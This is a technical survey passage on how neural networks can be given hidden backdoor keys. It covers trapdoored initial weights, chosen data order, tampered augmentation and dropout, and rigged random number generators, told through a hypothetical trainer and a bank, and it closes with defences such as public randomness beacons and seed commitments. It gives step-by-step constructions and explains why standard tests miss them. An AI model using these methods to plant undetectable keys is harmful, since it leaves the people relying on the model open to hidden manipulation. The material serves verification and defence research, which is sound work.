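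Cryptographers call the result "Gaussian pancakes". Choi and Wu (2026) illustrate it in *Lecture 16* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning as a round cloud of points made up of thin parallel layers. The layers are 1/γ apart, or about 0.16 for a key of length 6.3, while the whole cloud has a standard deviation of 1. Someone who looks along the layers sees the stripes, but from other directions the cloud looks like a normal distribution. Detection methods that search for a direction with unusual variance fail because stripes this fine barely change the variance, even along the key.

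The proof of undetectability assumes that an efficient detector exists and uses it to solve the CLWE-type problem:

1. Take m lists of numbers that are either ordinary normal draws or pancakes.
2. Use them as the first layer of a network, and train the second layer in the usual way.
3. Give the detector the complete network and the training data.
4. If the detector reports a trapdoor, answer "pancakes". Otherwise answer "normal".

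Step 2 is identical to the honest training procedure when the lists are normal draws and to Snoogle's when they are pancakes. A detector that did noticeably better than chance could therefore tell the two kinds of list apart equally well. Bruna and his co-authors had already shown that anyone who can do that efficiently can also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems involve finding short steps between grid points, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on their difficulty. The argument works for any efficient way of training the second layer, including methods meant to make the classifier robust against small changes.

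The detector in step 3 is also given the random numbers, so the bank could not determine whether Snoogle had planted a trapdoor by asking it to reveal them. The bank would need evidence of how Snoogle obtained them.

Like most such results, the guarantee is asymptotic: it applies as the numbers grow and does not establish that any particular size is safe for Snoogle. A shorter key also has a weaker guarantee of staying hidden, because the proof's hardness comes from the k coordinates where the key is non-zero. The guarantee for a key with ten non-zero entries rests on a lattice problem in only ten dimensions.

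Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar trapdoor for networks that use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The trainer gives the random weights slightly more variance in one secret direction that involves few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the units respond more strongly and pushes the output over the threshold. This key can therefore turn a refusal into an approval, but not the reverse. The trapdoor's undetectability relies on a different assumption, that no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network of connections.

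### Building the trapdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper contained proofs but no software. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues at Old Dominion University and a US government research laboratory built the Fourier-feature trapdoor with numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries. They wrote two programs for drawing the pancake weights. The simpler one draws numbers from a normal distribution and discards those that do not fit the key, about four in five at their main settings. The other uses an exact formula and discards nothing.

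For their main test they used 64 input numbers, 1,200 features, a key with ten non-zero entries and 6,000 training examples. The trapdoored model was right on 68.8% of cases and a clean model on 68.4%. Adding the real key changed 87% of the trapdoored model's predictions, fewer than the theory predicts. The team traced the shortfall to the tolerance τ, which their program had set to 0.1. That made √m · τ about 3.5, far too large for the margin. With τ at 0.001, √m · τ fell to 0.035, and the key changed 99.8% of predictions with the simpler program and 99.9% with the exact one.

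None of their six statistical tests distinguished the trapdoored model from a clean one. Three examined the first-layer weights, for instance checking whether they followed a normal distribution, and three compared the models' outputs. The differences did not grow as the key took up a larger share of the input, across ten combinations of sizes with up to 128 inputs and keys of up to 40 entries.

These tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. The team also ran them on two clean models and again found nothing, which suggests that the tests rarely raise false alarms but does not show that they would catch a real difference. None of the tests attacked the underlying lattice problem, which a determined examiner would naturally try with a key of only ten entries. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results do not show these sizes to be cryptographically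 meaningful. They did establish that planting this trapdoor takes no special cryptographic software and no more than ordinary programming skill.

Using a random vector in place of the real key changed about 49% of the predictions, which the team takes as a sign that the trapdoor responds only to the right key. But it also means that a loan applicant who knew nothing about the key could alter an application at random and have roughly an even chance of reversing the decision. Such an applicant would need about two attempts, compared with one for Snoogle's customers.

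The formula for the features explains why. A random step of length 1 typically shifts gᵢ · x by about 1, a full cycle of the cosine, so the features at the new point are nearly unrelated to those at the old one. The key is several times longer than such a step. Bogdanov and colleagues report a more general version of this weakness, which they credit to the cryptographers Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this construction than the key provides. Their measure of a trapdoor's strength compares what outsiders can achieve with what the key holder can, and this construction scores below 1. The proof that nobody can detect the key still stands, but the key adds little to what an attacker could do without it.

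### A key that makes different inputs look alike

A small change to the Fourier-feature trapdoor makes the model give two different inputs, x and x + s, the same output. The trainer makes the products gᵢ · s close to whole numbers instead of half-integers, so adding the key s shifts every cosine by complete cycles and leaves its value unchanged. Choi and Wu note that the trainer can make s arbitrarily long, so the two inputs may be very far apart. They call such a pair a semantic collision.

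Bogdanov and colleagues plant collisions in deeper networks and prove that outsiders cannot find comparable ones. Their models have the form

F(x) = R(Ax)

where x is a list of n whole numbers, such as pixel values, and A is a table of m rows and n columns. The product Ax compresses the n inputs into m numbers, one for each row. The entries of A are random draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them. Engineers use random compression of this kind because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. R stands for all the later layers, which can learn freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

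The trainer plants a key z, whose entries are all +1 or −1, by making Az almost zero. The procedure amounts to this:

1. Choose z at random.
2. For each row of A, draw an ordinary random row r and a random target t very close to zero.
3. Replace r with r − ((r · z − t)/n)z. The new row's product with z is exactly t.
4. Use the finished table as the first layer, and train the rest of the network in the normal way.

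Step 3 changes each weight only slightly. With 784 inputs, r · z is typically about 28 in size, so each weight moves by roughly 28/784, or 0.04, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the weights. To use the key, its holder adds z to any input x. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for x and return almost the same output.

With the key, Snoogle could only add one fixed pattern, or a multiple of it, to a picture and know that the model's output would barely change. It could not choose a forbidden picture and an innocent one and make the model confuse them, although the word "collision" might suggest that it could. The researchers ask at the end of their paper whether a trainer could plant stronger forms of control.

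They prove two bounds for this construction. The total variation distance between honest and trapdoored models, which limits how well any examiner can do, is

Õ(√(m/n))

where the Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The strength of the key is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β describes how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. This second bound relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, as in the Fourier-feature construction. Both bounds improve as the first layer compresses more. If it reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by β. The key holder would then get a vastly closer match than any efficient outsider, and even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have only a modest advantage.

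### How much the bounds guarantee at the sizes tested

To show that such networks can be useful, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which the frozen first layer reduces to 256 numbers. The network learned to place similar garments close together, and a simple classifier using its output identified about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. In their example, the network places a picture of an ankle boot much closer to its altered version than to a different ankle boot. They had to scale up the key to make the alteration larger and make all the pictures greyer to keep every pixel in range. These changes lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%.

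At this size the theory guarantees very little. The square root of 256/784 is about 0.57, and an examiner with that advantage, shown either a trapdoored or an ordinary model at random, would correctly judge which it was 79% of the time. The factors that Õ leaves out could make the bound even weaker. The strength bound is also weak, since 2^(784/256) is 8.4 and √(nm) is 448, which gives 0.02 before dividing by β. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, and the researchers leave a precise estimate of the statistical distance for later.

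An examiner could get some evidence of a planted key by adding up the squared weights. Planting a key removes nearly all of each row's variation in one direction, which lowers the row's sum of squared weights by about 1 on average. Over 256 rows, the total falls by about 256 from an expected 200,704. Chance alone makes this total vary with a standard deviation of about 634, so an examiner who only checked whether it was on the low side would be right about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues use this test to prove that their distance bound is nearly as tight as it can be.

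In a separate experiment with a single layer, 100 inputs and a planted key, they measured how well outsiders can do without the key. The figures below give the size of Az for the planted key and for the best vectors that three methods found. Smaller numbers mean a closer collision.

| Rows in A | Planted key | Shortest single column | "Cool" algorithm | "KernelRound" algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
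| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Cool and KernelRound come from earlier research on the same problem, and each figure for them is the best of 100 runs. The planted key was still about 190 million to 390 million times better than those results.

The theorem does not cover keys this strong. When the trainer forces Az so close to zero, honest and trapdoored tables are no longer statistically close, and an examiner with unlimited time could tell them apart. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient examiner could, but they have not proved it. A standard normality test found nothing suspicious in any row of a 30-row table.

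They did find one method, the LLL algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, that exposes a key if the trainer makes it too strong. It recovered planted keys in tables with up to 50 columns once Az was small enough. They expect rounding errors to defeat it in larger tables, but an examiner who calculated with more digits might get further.

### What a public random draw would establish

If the bank or some public procedure had supplied the random weights, Snoogle could not have fitted them to a key. But honest weights can contain keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible vectors with entries of +1 and −1, and if a single row has a product close enough to zero with probability q, the expected number of keys in an honest table is

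2ⁿ · qᵐ

Suppose a table A has 10 rows and 100 columns, and a vector z counts as a key if every entry of Az is within 0.02 of zero, when a typical entry would be about 10. Then q is about 0.0016, and the formula gives roughly 140 keys. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate vectors, so a random guess would find a key only about once in 10²⁸ attempts.

A public draw therefore shows only that nobody holds a key. One may still exist, as with the number d in Dual EC. The bank is still better off with a public draw, because attacking Snoogle's weights requires only a secret that Snoogle already has, while attacking publicly drawn weights requires a new way of solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. If someone found such a method, the honest table would be as vulnerable as the planted one, and a record of how it was made would not help.

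For stronger keys, an honest public draw rules out the trapdoor itself as well as anyone's knowledge of it. By the same formula, the expected number of keys as good as those in the collision experiment is below 10⁻⁷⁰ for an honest table with 10 rows, so in practice there are none. The same holds for the Fourier-feature trapdoor. In Collins and colleagues' first model, all 1,200 products had to fall within about 0.1 of a half-integer. For any given key, honest weights would meet that condition with a probability of about 0.2¹²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸³⁹, and there are far too few possible keys to make up for such odds.

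Odds like these also make grinding useless against this type of trapdoor. Grinding worked for the BADA55 curves because the desired property turned up once in thousands or trillions of tries. A trainer who fixed a key in advance and then tried seed after seed would never find one whose weights fit it. So even a seed that Snoogle picked itself would rule out both constructions, provided Snoogle had to expand it into weights with a standard generator it could not alter. A file of numbers that Snoogle merely described as random would not rule out either one.

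Using the key can also give it away. Both constructions add the same fixed vector to every input, so one altered input and its original are enough to reveal it. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps its logs might notice the same offset in many unrelated applications. With Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the recovered key would also be evidence against the trainer. No outsider could have found it with a feasible amount of computation, so whoever presents it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the person who drew the weights. The researchers suggest using this to prove ownership. A developer would reveal z, and others would check that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

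### Whether a key could survive full training

Both constructions need a first layer that keeps its initial values. Training changes nearly all of the initial random weights in most neural networks, including large language models, so neither proof applies to them as it stands. Bogdanov and colleagues also require that the later layers not compress their input, which excludes an ordinary classifier that reduces a picture to ten categories. This is why the Fashion-MNIST network produces positions instead of labels.

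Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer could plant a key in the initial weights that would still work after further training. They proved that a different trapdoor, based on digital signatures, can withstand further training, but it changes the network's structure, not just its random numbers. Collins and colleagues did not test whether a key in the initial weights could do the same, but they consider this a natural next experiment that would need no new theory.

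A rough calculation suggests that the Fourier-feature key is fragile. The key reverses a feature's sign by moving the cosine half a cycle. If training changed the product gᵢ · s by 0.25, the key would move the cosine by a quarter or three quarters of a cycle, and the feature would no longer reliably change sign. For a key of length 6.3, this takes a shift in gᵢ of only 0.04 along the key, when the weights have a standard deviation of 1. Whether training produces such a shift depends on the data, because each step moves gᵢ along some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs hardly vary in the direction of the key, training may leave the product almost unchanged. A trainer who knew the data in advance could look for such a direction, but the proof of undetectability assumes a randomly chosen key and might no longer hold.

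## Trapdoors planted through data order and other random choices in training

A key hidden in the initial weights has to survive training. A trainer who controls the later random choices avoids this problem, because the training steps themselves build the trapdoor into the weights. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues planted trapdoors in image classifiers by choosing which unaltered training pictures to use and when.

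The attacker controls only the step that groups training examples into batches. The malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the program that draws the random sample. The attacker never changes a picture, a label or a weight directly, so a bank that audited Snoogle's training data would find only genuine examples.

### Why the order matters

Because training steps build on one another, the effect of a batch depends on the batches before it. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of one complete pass through the data, called an epoch, as

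w_end = w₁ − η · Σ gⱼ + η² · Σ Hⱼgₖ + smaller terms

Here w₁ is the initial weights, gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at those weights, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum covers all the batches and is the same in any order. The second covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j, so it changes when two batches swap places.

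For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 0, and a step size η of 0.1. Batch A has the gradient w − 1, and batch B has the gradient 2(w + 1). If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.12. If B comes first, it moves to −0.2 and then to −0.08. Both orders would end at −0.1 if both gradients were computed at the starting weight.

Such differences are small, and ordinary shuffling makes most of them cancel out over a long run. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) examined what happens when they add up. He trained a small model on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. With ordinary shuffling, the model reached 0.30% accuracy after 5,000 epochs. With two fixed orders, one of them a random shuffle reused in every epoch, it reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. Another order prevented the model from learning at all. This is an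 extreme result on an artificial task, and no trapdoor was involved, but it means that someone who audits only the contents of a dataset can miss a choice that decides what the model learns.

### Reordering damages a model, and replacement plants the trapdoor

Shumailov and colleagues tested three kinds of interference, mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effect on CIFAR-10 |
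|---|---|---|
| Batch reordering | The sequence of the batches, whose contents stay the same | Accuracy falls from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% |
| Batch reshuffling | Which examples share a batch, with every example still used once per epoch | Accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing |
| Batch replacement | Which examples the program uses at all, so that some may repeat and others never appear | The model acquires a trapdoor |

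The damage from reordering alone varied widely. It changed the accuracy of a news-text classifier by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the program formed new batches in every epoch. In one run, an attack during only the tenth epoch still left accuracy about 3 points lower at the hundredth. These attacks sabotage the model for every user but don't give anyone a key to a trapdoor.

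An attacker usually plants a trapdoor by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training pictures and changing their labels. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Batch replacement is meant to achieve the same result without altering any pictures in the training data.

The data-order attack works because a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, so two batches with the same average gradient change the weights in the same way, whatever examples they contain. Suppose a model has two weights and a batch of altered pictures would give the gradient (1, 1). Two clean pictures with the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average. The attacker privately computes the gradient of an altered batch, draws many selections of clean examples, and trains on the one whose average gradient is closest. Shumailov and colleagues drew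 300 candidates each time. An attacker who cannot see the model trains a second one alongside it and uses the second model's gradients as an estimate.

An attacker cannot always find a close match. If every clean gradient were a multiple of (1, 2), no selection could produce (1, 1). Shumailov and colleagues' argument that an attacker can get as close as they like therefore assumes that the clean gradients vary in every direction. A network with millions of weights and 50,000 training examples cannot strictly meet this condition, because 50,000 gradients span at most 50,000 directions. Only experiments can show whether a rough match is good enough.

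In the main experiment, they trained a network normally for ten epochs and then gave it ten chosen batches. The table shows how often the finished model put pictures with the trigger into the attacker's category. The ± figures are standard deviations across different target categories.

| Training | 32 pictures per batch | 64 per batch | 128 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11% | 10% | 10% |
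| Altered pictures and labels | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Clean pictures, attacker sees the model | 91 ± 13% | 77 ± 17% | 69 ± 21% |
| Clean pictures, attacker does not see it | 56 ± 20% | 49 ± 23% | 68 ± 19% |

Shumailov and colleagues highlight figures of 99% with altered data, 91 ± 13% for an attacker who sees the model, and 68 ± 19% for one who does not. The last two come from different batch sizes, each the best for that attacker. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 78% and 84%, close to that of honestly trained models, so a test on clean pictures would not have revealed the attack.

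These results are for a flag-like trigger that spans the whole picture. With a trigger of nine white lines, the success rate was 22% to 34% for an attacker who saw the model and 16% to 18% for one who did not, compared with about 10% by chance. The attack is also less thoroughly hidden than the trapdoors in initial weights. It leaves no trace in the training examples, but it comes with no proof that someone examining the finished weights would find nothing.

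### What later research confirmed

Later studies give stronger support to the general claim that data order matters than to the claim that it can plant a trapdoor. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits a small network would see first, to try to make parts of it permanently inactive. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of this difference may be chance. They measured only accuracy and did not try to plant a trapdoor.

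Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, compare the results of several servers that repeat the same stretch of training. They acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker could plant a trapdoor by changing only the order of the training data, but none of the attacks they list as tests does this. Their method treats data order as one reason honest servers get different results. A check that tolerates such differences could also miss an order chosen to plant a trapdoor.

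Some evidence suggests that selecting clean data can steer language models too. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes how to pick unusual examples out of a harmless dataset. Fine-tuning (further training) on these examples easily undid a model's safety training, but this weakens the model for everyone and does not create a key.

Timing may limit the attack as well. In fine-tuning experiments with altered data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that triggers worked best when the altered examples were spread evenly through the run. Training on another 100,000 clean examples reduced the triggers' success to nearly zero. Shumailov and colleagues put their ten chosen batches at the end of training. A trapdoor planted early in a long run might fade in the same way.

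### Augmentation, dropout, data splits and noise

Many training programs also randomly rotate, blur or otherwise alter their pictures so that the model learns to ignore such changes. This is called augmentation. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid three trapdoors in this step. In the simplest, the program rotated some pictures by 45 degrees and changed their labels, which made the rotation the trigger. It worked on 100% of rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, and accuracy on normal pictures was 94.7%, against 94.4% for a model without the trapdoor. Anyone who checked the labels after augmentation could have caught it.

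Another of their attacks changes only the random settings of AugMix, a method that blends several randomly transformed versions of a picture. The attacker adjusts the settings until a batch of correctly labelled pictures has nearly the same gradient as an altered batch. Because the settings are continuous numbers, the attacker can improve them step by step instead of relying on random draws. Rance and colleagues report that this works significantly better than batch replacement. Honest augmentation could also have produced any picture the attack produces.

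Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, kept the number of dropped units the same but chose which ones to drop. When they always dropped the most active units, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%. When they dropped the units that were processing one category, the model stopped recognising that category.

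In the subtlest attack by Yuan and colleagues, a tenth of the units in one layer were trained on only a few pictures, all from a single category. The model then chose that category too often. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, only 47.1% of the pictures it labelled as apples were apples, compared with 81.7% for a model trained honestly. Its overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% for the honestly trained model. These results come from the best of several runs, which Yuan and colleagues think is fair because an attacker could also repeat the training and keep the best result. The attack creates a hidden bias rather than a trapdoor, since the errors occur without a key.

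An attacker could also exploit the random split between training and test data. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All* that someone who controls the split could leave out particular examples or whole categories, which might make the model less accurate or less fair. They describe this risk but do not test it.

Randomness also matters after training. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. It then certifies a radius within which no change to the input should alter that answer:

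R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The noise has standard deviation σ, p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32. If tampered noise raised the first share to 99% and lowered the second to 1%, the certified radius would rise to 0.58, although the model would be no more robust.

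Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, carried out such an attack by changing a few lines in the random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. The crudest version made all the noise positive, which inflated the certified radius by up to 81 times, and by at least half for 28% of the pictures. The attack did not change the model's weights, so even a perfect record of training would not have exposed the false certificates.

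### How machine-learning software handles randomness

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds. PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system's store of unpredictable data, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system clock. They report that Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, while JAX leaves the choice to the user. To their knowledge, no framework runs a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. Most only check basic properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same numbers.

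Their remedy, RNGGuard, searches a library's source code for functions that use random numbers and replaces unsafe calls while the program runs. It has two modes:

- The static mode enforces fixed rules. It supplies a generator seeded by the operating system where the program has not specified one. For differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect the people in the training data, it requires a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict.
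- The dynamic mode tests samples of 100 random numbers during training and issues a warning if they depart too far from the expected distribution.

In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, one epoch took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode (47% more) and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. With differential privacy, static mode added 16.5% to the epoch time and dynamic mode added 650%. In another benchmark with differential privacy, Prabhu and colleagues ran the tests in parallel with training and checked only every tenth sequence. An epoch then took 108 seconds, compared with 571 seconds with full testing and 55 seconds with no protection.

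RNGGuard can protect an honest developer from careless defaults and some compromised libraries. For example, it detected a tampered function that drew initial weights from the wrong distribution. It does not protect the public from the developer, who could switch it off, or train repeatedly with fresh seeds and release the model they liked best. Outsiders also cannot repeat a run that used a fresh seed from the operating system unless the developer saves and publishes that seed.

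Prabhu and colleagues count fixed and user-supplied seeds as weaknesses because an attacker might predict or manipulate them, but a publicly known seed helps anyone who wants to check a released model. In differential privacy, the need to keep the seed secret conflicts directly with the need to check the model, because anyone who has the seed can compute the noise and subtract it. One system took its seed from the server's clock, so an attacker who knew the starting time to within ten seconds would have had to try only about 2²³ seeds, or roughly 10 million.

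### Why a chosen sequence can pass every test

Statistical tests catch crude tampering, but they need large samples to catch subtle changes reliably. Dahiya and colleagues ran NIST's 15 randomness tests on their altered generators, and three of the tests exposed even the subtlest versions when each sample contained a million bits. The same three tests mostly missed those versions in samples of up to about 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for them is only 100 bits. A separate test for normally distributed noise failed to detect one of the altered generators even with 5,000 numbers. RNGGuard tests samples of 100 numbers, so it would probably miss that generator too.

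Larger samples would help detect a consistently biased generator, but not a single sequence that someone picked on purpose. An honest generator produces every sequence of 100 bits with the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bits alone can't establish whether a generator drew them or a person selected them. A test can only reject sequences with some pattern that is rare among random ones, and it has to accept nearly all the others, or it would constantly reject honest generators. Dahiya and colleagues accordingly call NIST's test suite a measure of "badness and not goodness".

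Suppose one data order in a million has a property the trainer wants, and this property is unrelated to the patterns the tests look for. If each of 15 tests rejects 1% of honest sequences, together they reject at most 15%. At least 85% of the useful orders then pass every test, and the trainer can run the tests in private and discard any orders that fail. Trapdoored initial weights are even harder to detect, because under a standard assumption no efficient test can distinguish them from honest ones.

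A trainer who can publish any list and call it random can choose from about 10²¹³²³⁶ orderings of 50,000 examples, while a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion of them. Having to derive the order from a seed would make batch replacement much harder. Each chosen batch in the 2021 experiment was the best of 300, so a seed would give ten equally good batches in a row only about once in 300¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁴, tries. A trainer could improve these odds by settling for fewer batches or weaker matches. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must be able to "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches and datapoints".

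## Fixing a training run's random choices in public

Goldwasser and colleagues propose three remedies. The client can supply the model's random values, the trainer can prove that it sampled them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly by coin flipping, a technique that lets parties who distrust each other agree on a random result. None of these changes how the model learns, but each requires people to trust someone different.

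### Who should supply the randomness

The bank's simplest solution is to supply the seed itself. It picks 32 random bytes, sends them to Snoogle after Snoogle has handed over its code, and doesn't have to convince anyone else. The public cannot do this, because whoever picks a seed on its behalf could also grind for a useful one. If a government agency supplied the seed for a widely used model, users would depend on the agency's honesty, just as users of Dual EC depended on the NSA's.

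A trainer who wants to prove correct sampling has to show more than that the initial weights came from a particular seed. They also have to show that they did not try a million other seeds first. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data:

seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, which lets them run several experiments on the same data. Choi and colleagues designed this method to stop a trainer from inventing a second, false training history. It does little against grinding, because r alone allows 4.3 billion seeds and the trainer can also get a new seed by adding a space to one document. The method would suit a bank that provides the data and fixes r itself, since Snoogle could then change neither.

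Jointly generated values are better for a public release, and anyone can already get them from a randomness beacon. A group of independent organisations runs one called drand, which publishes a new value every three seconds. Each member signs the round with its share of a secret key, and combining enough of these partial signatures produces the random value. Cloudflare's *Randomness generation* explains that any large enough set of valid partial signatures gives the same result, and that a smaller group can neither predict nor bias it. NIST also runs a beacon, which NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes as a prototype that posts 512 signed random bits every 60 seconds. After Dual EC, some people may not want to rely on NIST alone.

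### From a commitment to a finished model

NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft guide, explains how to make random choices that others can check afterwards. Its main example is selecting polling places for an election audit. Adapted to training, the procedure is:

1. Number and hash every training example. Combine the hashes in a hash tree, which produces one short value, the root, that changes if any example changes. Hash the code and the settings too.
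2. Write a statement that contains these hashes and names the beacon, the exact time T of the value to use, the purpose of each seed, and what to do if the beacon fails.
3. Publish a commitment H, the hash of the code and the statement together, well before T.
4. At time T, take the beacon value R and compute Z = hash(H, R).
5. Compute V = hash(0, Z), and then seedᵢ = hash(1, V, i) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Use seed 1 for the initialisation, seed 2 for the data order, seed 3 for dropout, and further seeds for any other random choices.
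6. Train the model with these seeds.
7. Publish the statement, the seeds, hashes of the initial and final weights, and a log of everything that departed from the plan.

The statement has to assign each seed to a purpose because a trainer could otherwise choose the assignment after seeing the seeds. Six seeds could be assigned in 720 ways, which would give the trainer 9.5 bits of choice. The list of purposes also has to cover every random choice, including the split between training and test data and, as Prabhu and colleagues note, the random regions that certain image models use to shrink a picture.

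Two papers describe similar records without the beacon. Berghoff's *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes a signed hash tree that covers the architecture, the optimisation method, the seeds, the examples in every batch and the initial weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes publishing a seed for each run and hashes of the data, settings, starting weights and final weights. A trainer could enter a hand-picked seed in either record. The beacon value adds evidence of where the seed came from.

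Reinforcement learning does not fit step 1, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and nobody can hash those attempts in advance. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude it from their scheme. A developer could still commit to the tasks, the code that grades the attempts, and the rule for deriving the seeds. In principle, these commitments and the weights at each step would then determine the attempts.

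### Why the commitment must come first

If the trainer could see R before publishing H, they could keep changing a comment in the code, recomputing H and Z, and testing the resulting seeds. The finished record would look exactly like an honest one. Leaving H out of the calculation of Z would not solve the problem, because the trainer would know the initial weights and the data order in advance and could tailor the data or the settings to them. Choi and colleagues point out that no known method lets a trainer who does not yet know the weights design examples that push them in a chosen direction.

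*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses the same order of events for a system that pays people to train models. The seed does not exist until someone has submitted the training task, so a model they prepared beforehand fails the check. The same order also applies when a beacon selects which parts of a run others will recheck. *SciCheck* (2026) warns that such spot checks work only if the trainer commits to the whole run before seeing the draws. Otherwise, the trainer can falsify whatever remains after the last draw.

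If the seed arrives after the commitment, the trainer also loses most of the freedom to choose batches. With 50,000 examples and 128 in a batch, a trainer who controls the sampling can choose each batch from about 10³⁸⁶ possible sets. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calculates that with public randomness, someone who wants to pass off one batch as another can choose only from the batches in that epoch, of which there are 391 in this example. The paper argues that this makes forgery far less likely, but does not prove that the remaining chance is negligible.

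The commitment has to name one exact beacon value. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol in which several independent servers record when a commitment arrives, and a later value from the drand beacon selects which items of a private dataset an auditor sees. When three servers each used the next value after the commitment reached them, a one-second spread in arrival times made them disagree in about a third of trials. In training, such a disagreement would let the developer choose between two seeds. To fix this, the researchers had the commitment name the beacon round whose value would be used, and servers rejected it if it arrived less than a second before that round. With these rules, the servers never disagreed about any of the 807 submissions they accepted.

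### Dishonest beacons and withheld contributions

The procedure also depends on the beacon being secure. NIST considers an attacker who takes over the software of a beacon like its own. If the hardware could produce about 2²⁰ signatures a minute, the attacker could try about a million candidate values before each deadline and publish one with a one-in-a-million property. Preparing a whole day's values in advance could give them about 10 more bits of control.

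To help a dishonest trainer this way, the attacker would have to recognise a useful value almost immediately. That is possible if the property is visible in the initial weights, but not if it appears only after weeks of training. A beacon operator who leaks future values is more dangerous, because the trainer could spend months altering the code and data to suit a known value before publishing the commitment.

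NIST's remedy is to combine two beacons, each of which commits to a secret number one round before revealing it. As in the joint choice of a constant, a dishonest beacon operator could still withhold the secret and force another attempt. The trainer's statement should therefore specify what happens in that case, and people should treat repeated failures as suspicious.

Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network, has a beacon with the same weakness. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) describes how 32 participants in each round take turns contributing a value they can withhold but not choose. A group that gets a tenth of all turns controls the last three in about one round in a thousand, and can then choose among eight seeds. Even if it controlled the last ten turns and could choose among 1,024 seeds, it would have only a 0.1% chance of getting a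 property that one seed in 2²⁰ has.

Some designs pass the contributions through a calculation that is slow to perform but quick to check, so that nobody knows the result in time to decide whether to withhold their contribution. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) warns that withholding becomes possible again if whoever completes the calculation can decide whether to publish the result. In drand, a single member gains nothing by withholding, because the others can produce the same value without that member. But a group large enough to produce a signature could collude to compute future values and pass them to a trainer.

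### What a million trials would cost

Without a beacon, a trainer can grind through as many seeds as their computing resources allow. If a property occurs once in 2²⁰ seeds, trying 2²⁰ seeds finds it with probability 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰), or about 63%. The total work depends on how much the trainer has to compute for each seed before they can recognise the property.

| What one trial requires | Time per trial | Time for 2²⁰ trials on one processor | Cost |
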